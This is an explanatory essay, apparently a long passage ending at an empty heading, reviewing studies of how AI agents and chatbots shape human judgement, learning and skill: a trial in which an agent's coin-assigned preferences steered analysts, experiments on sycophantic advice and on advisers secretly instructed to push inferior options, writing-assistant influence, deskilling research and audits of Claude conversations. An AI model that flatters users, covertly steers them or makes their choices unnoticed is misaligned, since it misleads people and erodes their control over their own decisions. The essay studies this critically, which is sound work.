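Across the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect of the agent's preference, *a* − *b*, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

The two figures are consistent. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then in 72% of the choices the analyst would have chosen either option, depending on the coin. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option regardless, and the coin matched it about half the time, which adds 14 points of agreement that the agent didn't cause.

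Analysts stated a preference before the agent did in only 38 cases. When the agent then disagreed, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent objected to two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is usually sensible, but coin flips had decided which side the agent took, and with different results it would have supported the original plan just as honestly.

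Most analysts did not have a position to begin with. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so the analysts mostly heard an honest argument for one option and no argument for the other.

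The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extension, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Analysts also had little left to decide by that stage, because an estimate well above or below the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation.

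The agent had already influenced the estimate, though. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, as the researchers had not committed to it in advance. But it fits the distinction between formal and real authority, since the analysts signed the recommendation while the agent's preferences did much to determine it. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would be checking the step where the agent had the least direct influence.

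### Reasons without a source

After the task, the analysts explained each choice from memory, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

This isn't evidence that they were hiding anything. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and an analyst who now believes that yield per hectare is the better measure can answer truthfully without saying where she heard the argument. The trial can't show how many found the argument convincing and how many went along with it to finish the job. Either way, a board couldn't tell from these explanations how much the agent had contributed, though it could from records of the conversation, if anyone kept them.

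The analysts' sense of ownership was more divided than some headlines suggested, with 52% of the 50 rating the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Confidence barely differed between analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices, who rated theirs at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who had departed from it at least once, who averaged 73. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

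People also overlook human influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. The Anthropic trial had no group in which a human colleague argued for the randomly chosen option, so it can't show whether analysts defer more to an AI than to a persuasive person.

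### What the AI improved

Eleven more analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI and in 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

The analysts were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the 11 may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Because the share is based on only 11 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone. A board would probably be better off with a sound analysis whose assumptions were chosen by coin flip than with a wrong calculation. The finding makes it hard to recommend that analysts stop using agents, and it helps explain why they deferred. Analysts come to trust an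 assistant that gets the code right, and they can easily extend that trust to questions that coding skill doesn't qualify it to answer.

### How far the result carries

The agent had instructions to take a side and defend it, so the 72 points measure an amplified preference. An ordinary agent may mention an option in passing or offer both, and the trial did not test how many analysts would follow such an agent. The stakes were also invented. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the farming business, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A department head choosing a marking scheme for her own subject might keep to her own view more often. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, a minor flaw given the size of the main effect.

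Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. But the trial had only 50 participants, so the researchers could have detected only large differences between such groups.

Ordinary agents also have preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly without assigning it preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. Each run had five choices with two options each, which allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular combination about 3% of the time.

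Because of the coin toss, analysts in the trial were pushed in different directions, whereas in ordinary use an agent would push them all the same way. Suppose 100 analysts working alone would split evenly over whether small farms should count as much as large ones, and all of them use an agent that favours equal weight. If the agent had as much influence as in the trial, 72 would follow it and the other 28 would split evenly, so 86 would choose equal weight. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus among teams that use the same model.

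Disagreement between analysts can be useful. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, which showed readers how much the answer depended on the analysts' choices. If all 29 had used one AI model's default choices, nobody would have seen that uncertainty. Uniform choices have an advantage in other settings. Students might reasonably prefer that every school resolve a borderline question the same way, provided that someone with the authority to set the rule has done so.

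### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with a partner, friend or colleague, where there is often no correct answer about who should apologise. Even a chatbot with no preferred outcome can influence the quarrel by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, who received either flattering or less flattering advice about a conflict. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The flattering advice made people less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. Yet they rated it as better, trusted the system more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A supplier that trained its model on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse without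 intending to.

The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This may explain the effect, although the analysis was exploratory. The one-sided case that the analysts heard and the summary that omits the petition leave out information in a similar way.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, and a person who says she won't apologise may do so the next morning. Repairing a relationship also isn't always the better choice. Someone whose friend keeps borrowing money may be right to stop making up with him, and a chatbot that always urged reconciliation would also be biased. The stronger evidence against flattery is that people preferred the advice that told them less about the other side, so their satisfaction can't serve as a check on flattery.

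Satisfaction fails as a check on advice even when the adviser works against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. In it, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI. One group had a neutral adviser, another had one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and a third had one with the same instruction that also used established persuasion techniques.

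The two advisers with hidden aims caused a roughly fivefold to eightfold increase in the odds that people would prefer an inferior option. If one person in five would have preferred it anyway (odds of 1 to 4), a fivefold increase in the odds raises the share to 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In emotional decisions, 86.5% and 75.6% of people still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one.

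In this experiment, unlike the analysts' trial, the researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best. It is easy to accept that a product that doesn't exist is an inferior option, but more debatable that complaining about a friend without reflecting on the quarrel is one, because some people might sensibly want to do that for an evening. Few companies would knowingly instruct a chatbot to recommend the worst choice, though one that earned a commission on subscriptions would have a reason to favour them.

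### Writing in someone else's words

Writing assistants can influence opinions without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to suggest text for or against social media. The suggestions changed the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts, and also the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

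A more recent paper, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), suggests how a model's words end up in people's writing. For each of three political proposals, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. The researchers then gave a language model just one of these three things and had it write a paragraph, which they asked the participants to edit until it reflected their opinion.

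The writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were tiny. The rate stayed below 30% whichever of the three inputs the model had received. When the model received only a rating, such as 80, it could infer that the writer favoured the proposal but not why, so it had to supply the reasons. Even then, the writers left more than 70% of the paragraphs unedited.

Some of these writers may have agreed with the model's reasons, or thought them better than their own. Others had just written about the same proposal and may have had little patience left for a text that nobody would hold them to. The low rate of editing shows that the text can differ from what a writer would have said, but not that the writer's opinion has changed. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinion change separately, with an older and much weaker model.

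*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds interviews with people who had written with an opinionated assistant. They generally felt in control because they could accept or delete each suggestion. One participant disagreed with the assistant's positive stance but still accepted a few of its suggestions, partly to explore how the tool worked. Several said that accepting suggestions could take a text in a direction they hadn't planned, though another, when asked directly, didn't think the AI had influenced them. Interviews can't show how common this is. But being able to delete any sentence is a weak safeguard if writers are reacting to sentences one at a time and have stopped deciding what the piece should argue.

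### When deferring is reasonable

People regularly defer on open questions, and they often should. A new teacher follows her department's way of marking and an editor the house style, because settling every question afresh would leave little time for the work. If two options are equally good and lead to the same result, it makes no difference whether the choice comes from a colleague, a coin toss or a model.

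An analyst can check whether different defensible choices lead to the same result. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and an agent that writes code quickly can run them all. If 15 of the 16 put the gain above the board's threshold, the analyst can safely accept the agent's choices. If only eight do, the result depends on the choices, and the board needs to know that before it acts. Turner proposes a similar test. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why the choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. A teacher can apply this test to a marking scheme by asking whether the order of the class would change if originality counted for more and structure for less.

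The test doesn't show which option to choose when the results differ. Sometimes a specialist convention settles the matter, and then a well-informed model may be a better guide than a tired analyst. But in *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026), an expert software engineer, sees faults in how models write software by default, which makes him less willing to trust their defaults in accounting or law, where he couldn't spot the faults. People are most tempted to defer to a model in fields they don't know well. Their own judgement is also least reliable there, so the sensible alternative is often to ask a person who knows the field, which costs more.

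Other choices depend on whose interests count. Whether a small farm should matter as much as a large one depends on what the cooperative owes its members, and statistical skill does not give the analyst or the agent any more right than others to decide that. The analyst could have asked the board what it meant by productivity. Likewise, whether a summary opens with the savings or the petition affects which side of the argument readers see first, and a person deciding whether to apologise to a friend is deciding what sort of friend to be. An AI can usefully set out the options in all these cases. But if it also makes the choice without anyone noticing that there was one, the people affected lose the chance to argue for the other option.

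## Whether skill and judgement weaken with use

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. Teachers and editors will use these tools for years, and many people fear that such long use will leave teachers and editors unable to do the work themselves. That fear combines three claims, which need different evidence: people may think less while they use AI, learn less from a task they do with it, or lose a skill they already had.

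People who use AI may think less about a task, lose a skill they had, or never learn it, and any of these can happen without the others. An experienced teacher who lets a program draft her comments probably thinks less about them that evening, yet she may mark just as well next year. A trainee who does the same may never learn to write useful comments, without losing any skill she had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that the loss of an existing skill is relatively easy to detect, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. There is no such record for a trainee who never learned the skill.

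### Thinking less while using AI

The best-known evidence that skill and judgement weaken with AI use comes from surveys. In 2025 Michael Gerlich published a survey of 666 people in Britain, in which those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores on average. Younger people used the tools more and also had lower scores.

A survey taken at one moment can't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. Suppose 100 younger people average 50 on a thinking test, 100 older people average 70, and AI has no effect on either group. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 54 and everyone else 66. A researcher can adjust for age, but other differences between heavy users and everyone else may go unmeasured. The cause may also run the other way, since people who find analysis tiring have more reason to hand it to AI. *A minimal dynamical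 model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys of this kind and concludes that they don't establish a decline in skill.

Repeating a survey can show whether skill weakens only if the survey measures ability. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned people in three waves as their use of AI rose, and interpreted their answers as a sign of eroding skill. But the answers concern people's confidence in solving and checking problems, which may fall after they watch a machine solve one in seconds, even if they have not become any worse at solving or checking them.

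Records of behaviour are more convincing. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million pieces of work by students on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform whose owner, McGraw Hill, employs four of the five researchers. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who presumably had less access to chatbots.

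The researchers checked their explanation against a related placement test. Students who took it without supervision also sped up on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, while supervised students did not. If students had become quicker at algebra, both groups should have sped up. The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns and did not observe it, but it is hard to think of another cause that would fit them all.

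Spending less time on one part of a task doesn't always mean thinking less about the whole. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who could use AI to study a topic and write an essay spent 12% less time writing than those who couldn't, but 10% more time reading and searching. Their total study time did not change. Whether writing less is a loss depends on what the essay was for, since some students work out what they think by writing.

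### Teaching pupils to question a chatbot

If people think less because they don't know what to check, teaching might help. In an experiment reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (April 2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer, and asking again if it fell short.

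Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half of these questions, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer.

| What pupils did | With the workshop | Without it |
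|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested question that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting such a question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The largest change was in how often they asked a second question, a habit a teacher could encourage without much training. But they still accepted about half of the poor questions, and their scores rose by only about one point.

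The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. All the pupils had the chatbot throughout, so the experiment measured how they used it, not what they could do alone. It also did not test whether the habit lasted beyond two days. An earlier experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not stop pupils accepting wrong answers from ChatGPT, so the benefit may depend on what pupils practise in the lesson.

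### Learning less from the task

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most influential experiment on learning, which involved nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then sat an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

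The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had their usual notes and textbook, others also had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor using the same model. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score without help, out of 100 |
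|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's averages plus the effects Bastani and colleagues estimated. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its pupils' exam scores differed from the textbook group's by only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both tools very successful.

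The chatbot's wrong answers do not seem to explain the harm. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not make its users significantly worse at the matching exam problem. Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent the harm, and could increase it by giving pupils less reason to try the practice problems themselves.

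Pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The exam came straight after practice, so it measured what pupils learned in one session, not what they would remember at the end of the year.

Experiments with adults and a newer model suggest the same. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked without it. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

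A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who hadn't, a smaller gap than in the first experiment but still statistically significant. They also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could have been due to chance. Among those with AI, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so part of that difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

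These adults had missed some practice, and perhaps they also resented losing a tool that had been doing the work for them, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. They can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, and detecting a lasting loss of skill would require a test some weeks later.

### When students learned more

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary chatbots. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat clearer and more relevant essays without help.

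As in the fractions experiment, what people asked the chatbot for seemed to matter. Students who mainly had it explain ideas kept their gains, while those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same weakness. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided which pupils would get hints and which could get answers.

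The undergraduates also had a different kind of task, learning a subject they knew little about, so a chatbot could teach them something. The Turkish pupils had just had the lesson and mainly needed practice. The paper combines its results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and finds an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about seven others. Individual results vary widely, and the losses often come from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner.

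The largest contrary result came in November 2026. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also run the Turkish experiment. Instructors built the AI tools they thought would suit their own classes, and the team then randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would start a term later. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers.

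In exams that students sat without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), so the true gain could be anything from trivial to very large. The trial could not show which tools worked, and it left out classes that had changed their instructor or curriculum. Students in the comparison classes could presumably also use ordinary chatbots at home. The trial therefore shows that adding well-designed tools can help, but it provides little evidence on whether students would learn more if they had no access to AI.

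*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. It counted gains as equivalent if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so either kind of tutor could still have a modest advantage.

The ALEKS records are less encouraging about what students do when nobody designs the tool for them. Rismanchian and colleagues looked at randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, which showed whether students had retained what they had studied. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval that runs from a fall of 2% to one of 44%. If students had previously got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would leave them with about 53%. The same comparison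 on unsupervised tests showed an 85% rise in the odds, so a change in the curriculum is an unlikely explanation.

### Losing a skill that people already had

To show that AI weakens an existing skill, a study has to begin with people who are already competent, because a pupil who learns too little from practice has not lost a skill. In the best-known study of this kind, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed by doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the system marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Doctors especially want to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

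The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after, when the same centres were using AI for other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with the 184 expected at the earlier rate.

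This comparison can't separate the AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Three rival explanations are plausible:

- **Workload.** Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired.
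- **Patient mix.** Older patients have more adenomas, for example, so a younger group would lower the rate even if the doctors were as good as ever. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.
- **Time trend.** Detection may have been falling anyway, or may vary with the season. Two periods of three months can't reveal this, and there was no group of similar centres without AI to compare.

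*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports other published objections. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and it found no significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced growths. Doctors who had lost skill would probably do worse on these two measures too, although a study of this size could miss a moderate decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

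| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

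Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the system was on. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear might search the screen less widely without AI, then recover the habit within weeks. The skill would not be lost in that case, but a patient examined before the habit returned would be no better off than if it were.

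The remaining evidence is thin. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection, but doctors could also have improved with practice over so long a period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one. Lasting loss of skill is therefore the least well supported of the three claims, though Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to look for it.

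### What a test of teachers and editors would need

None of these studies tracked teachers' or editors' own judgement over time. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* found that trainee teachers who prepared with AI designed worse lessons than those who prepared by reading, but it compared work from one course and doesn't show a change in anyone's judgement. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) asked writers what they did to maintain their skills, partly because professionals may not notice their own decline and often play it down.

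The results from endoscopy may not carry over to marking. A doctor using AI still inspects the whole bowel, so she keeps practising most of the skill. A teacher who approves suggested marks may stop assessing essays herself, and would then get much less practice.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how well people perform with a tool from how using it affects their own abilities. A school's ordinary records mix the two, so a good study would test teachers with the AI switched off.

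The study could randomly assign 300 teachers to three groups. The first would mark with the program all year, the second would use it for most classes but mark one class without it, and the third would never use it. All of them would mark a fresh set of essays without the program before the study and at the end of each term, and a panel of examiners who didn't know the groups would set the reference marks. The panel's standards may drift, so it should re-mark some old essays each time. The second group would show whether a little regular practice is enough to preserve the skill.

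The number of essays matters because a teacher may judge one essay well and the next badly. Suppose the distance between her mark and the panel's varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 5 points. If she marks 30 essays before and 30 after, the uncertainty in her average change, measured as a standard error, is:

5 × √(2 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.3 points

One teacher's results would not reveal a real decline of one point. Averaging over 100 teachers reduces the standard error to about 0.13 points, which would make a one-point decline easy to detect. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because teachers would also differ in how much they changed. A head teacher therefore can't tell from a few essays whether one colleague is losing her skill.

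Because marks show only part of a teacher's judgement, the researchers should also ask teachers to explain borderline decisions. At the end of the year, they should have the teachers review suggested marks with planted errors, to see whether those who had used the program most caught the fewest. If so, the researchers could take the program away for a term and test those teachers again. A quick recovery would suggest a lapse of attention, and a slow one would suggest a loss of skill.

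Editors are harder to test, because a panel can't supply a single right summary of the library story. Researchers could assign editors by coin toss, as in the analysts' trial, to use one of two tools for a year. One tool would tend to emphasise costs and savings, and the other the people affected. All the editors would then summarise new stories without AI. If the two groups chose different facts, the tools would have changed the editors' own sense of what matters, even if every summary was defensible. Comparing them with a separate group that had worked without AI would show whether they had also become worse at noticing what a draft leaves out.

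## What records of real use show

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task and often planted the errors. Records of ordinary use show what people ask AI to do when they choose the task themselves. Conversation logs include the questions and answers, but not what the user did afterwards. Audits of published text can estimate how much of it a model wrote, but rarely show who checked it. Reports of single errors can show how a mistake got past each person who might have caught it, but not how common such mistakes are.

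### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team left the reading to language models. One model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on three scales from "none" to "severe".

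The scales concern a user's beliefs, values and actions. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. If the chatbot hears only her side and agrees that the friend is manipulative, her beliefs may become less accurate, which Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion. If she asks who was in the wrong and simply adopts its verdict, she may judge the quarrel by values she doesn't hold (value judgement distortion). If the chatbot writes a message ending the friendship and she sends it unchanged, she may act against her own values (action distortion).

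Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

| Distortion of | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
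| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential distortion. The log would show that the chatbot called the friend manipulative, but not whether the friend is manipulative, whether the woman already thought so, or whether the woman ignored the answer and rang her friend that evening. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls both the treatment and what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could do harm, but the patient is harmed only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests.

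The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me". The researchers found no signs that a distortion of values had taken effect. They consider these figures a lower bound, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. But the figures depend on a model's interpretation of the user's account alone, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

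The severe rates are less certain than they look, because a few misrated moderate cases can make up much of a rare category. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that includes any moderate cases rated as severe. The table implies about 8,850 moderate cases of action distortion in a million conversations, and 167 severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated 1% of the moderate cases as severe, about 88 of the 167 would be mistakes. The first model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that mattered, which would make the rates too low.

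Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. This assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. The estimate also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who has several such conversations is counted each time.

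Rates also vary widely by topic. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations and rarely raised a concern. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale. That 8% is therefore a better starting point than the average for judging the risks of personal advice, although most of those cases were moderate.

Claude seldom pushed people into any of this. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer. They also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, which fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering advice. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but people who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly. In the same feedback data, the share of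 conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or a different mix of users gave feedback.

### Who sets the direction

Most people who use Claude appear to stay in charge of the work. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers, all at Stanford, wrote the questions, a model answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic gave them only the totals. In 72% of the conversations, a person led and the AI assisted. In 18%, the AI worked alone or with very little human input. That share was 59% for conversations about making slides and 5% for those about personal medical questions.

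In 56% of the chatbot conversations that the model could assess, the task affected other people, was hard to undo, or could be costly. The share of people who used an answer unchanged fell as the stakes rose, from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for those with the highest stakes, such as legal contracts. Some of that 13% may have edited the text later, outside the chat.

The pattern changes in conversations with the highest stakes. Users substantially reworked the answer in 52% of these, compared with 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, and the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this in two ways. They describe these users in one passage as examining the output most closely before relying on it, but warn in another that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. The totals are consistent with both interpretations,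 because a person who asks what a clause in a contract means may be checking it or may have given up on judging it herself.

Leading a conversation also gives people less control than the term suggests. The 50 analysts in the farming trial gave their agent instructions, and a model reading the logs would probably have classified most of them as leading. Yet most of their analytical choices followed the agent's preferences, which had been set by coin flips. A log that shows who gave the instructions may therefore not show who supplied the assumptions.

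The records can also miss errors that users don't notice. About half the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. An invented statement was the source in 8% of those, or about 4% of all conversations. That figure probably leaves out invented statements that users believed, since these would cause no friction.

The percentages are rough. To test each question, the researchers labelled ten conversations from a public collection by hand. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until all the labels matched. Because those ten examples had guided the wording, the match is weak evidence that the model labelled the next quarter of a million conversations accurately. Anthropic, which gave three outside groups this kind of access, reports that some questions that worked on the public collection produced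 misleading categories on Claude's data, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

Schools and newsrooms are also largely missing from the data. The pilot left out customers with team or enterprise accounts and companies that build Claude into their own products, according to Anthropic's appendix. The data might include a teacher who uses a personal account at home, but it would not include one who approves marks in software the school has bought.

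### AI text in newspapers

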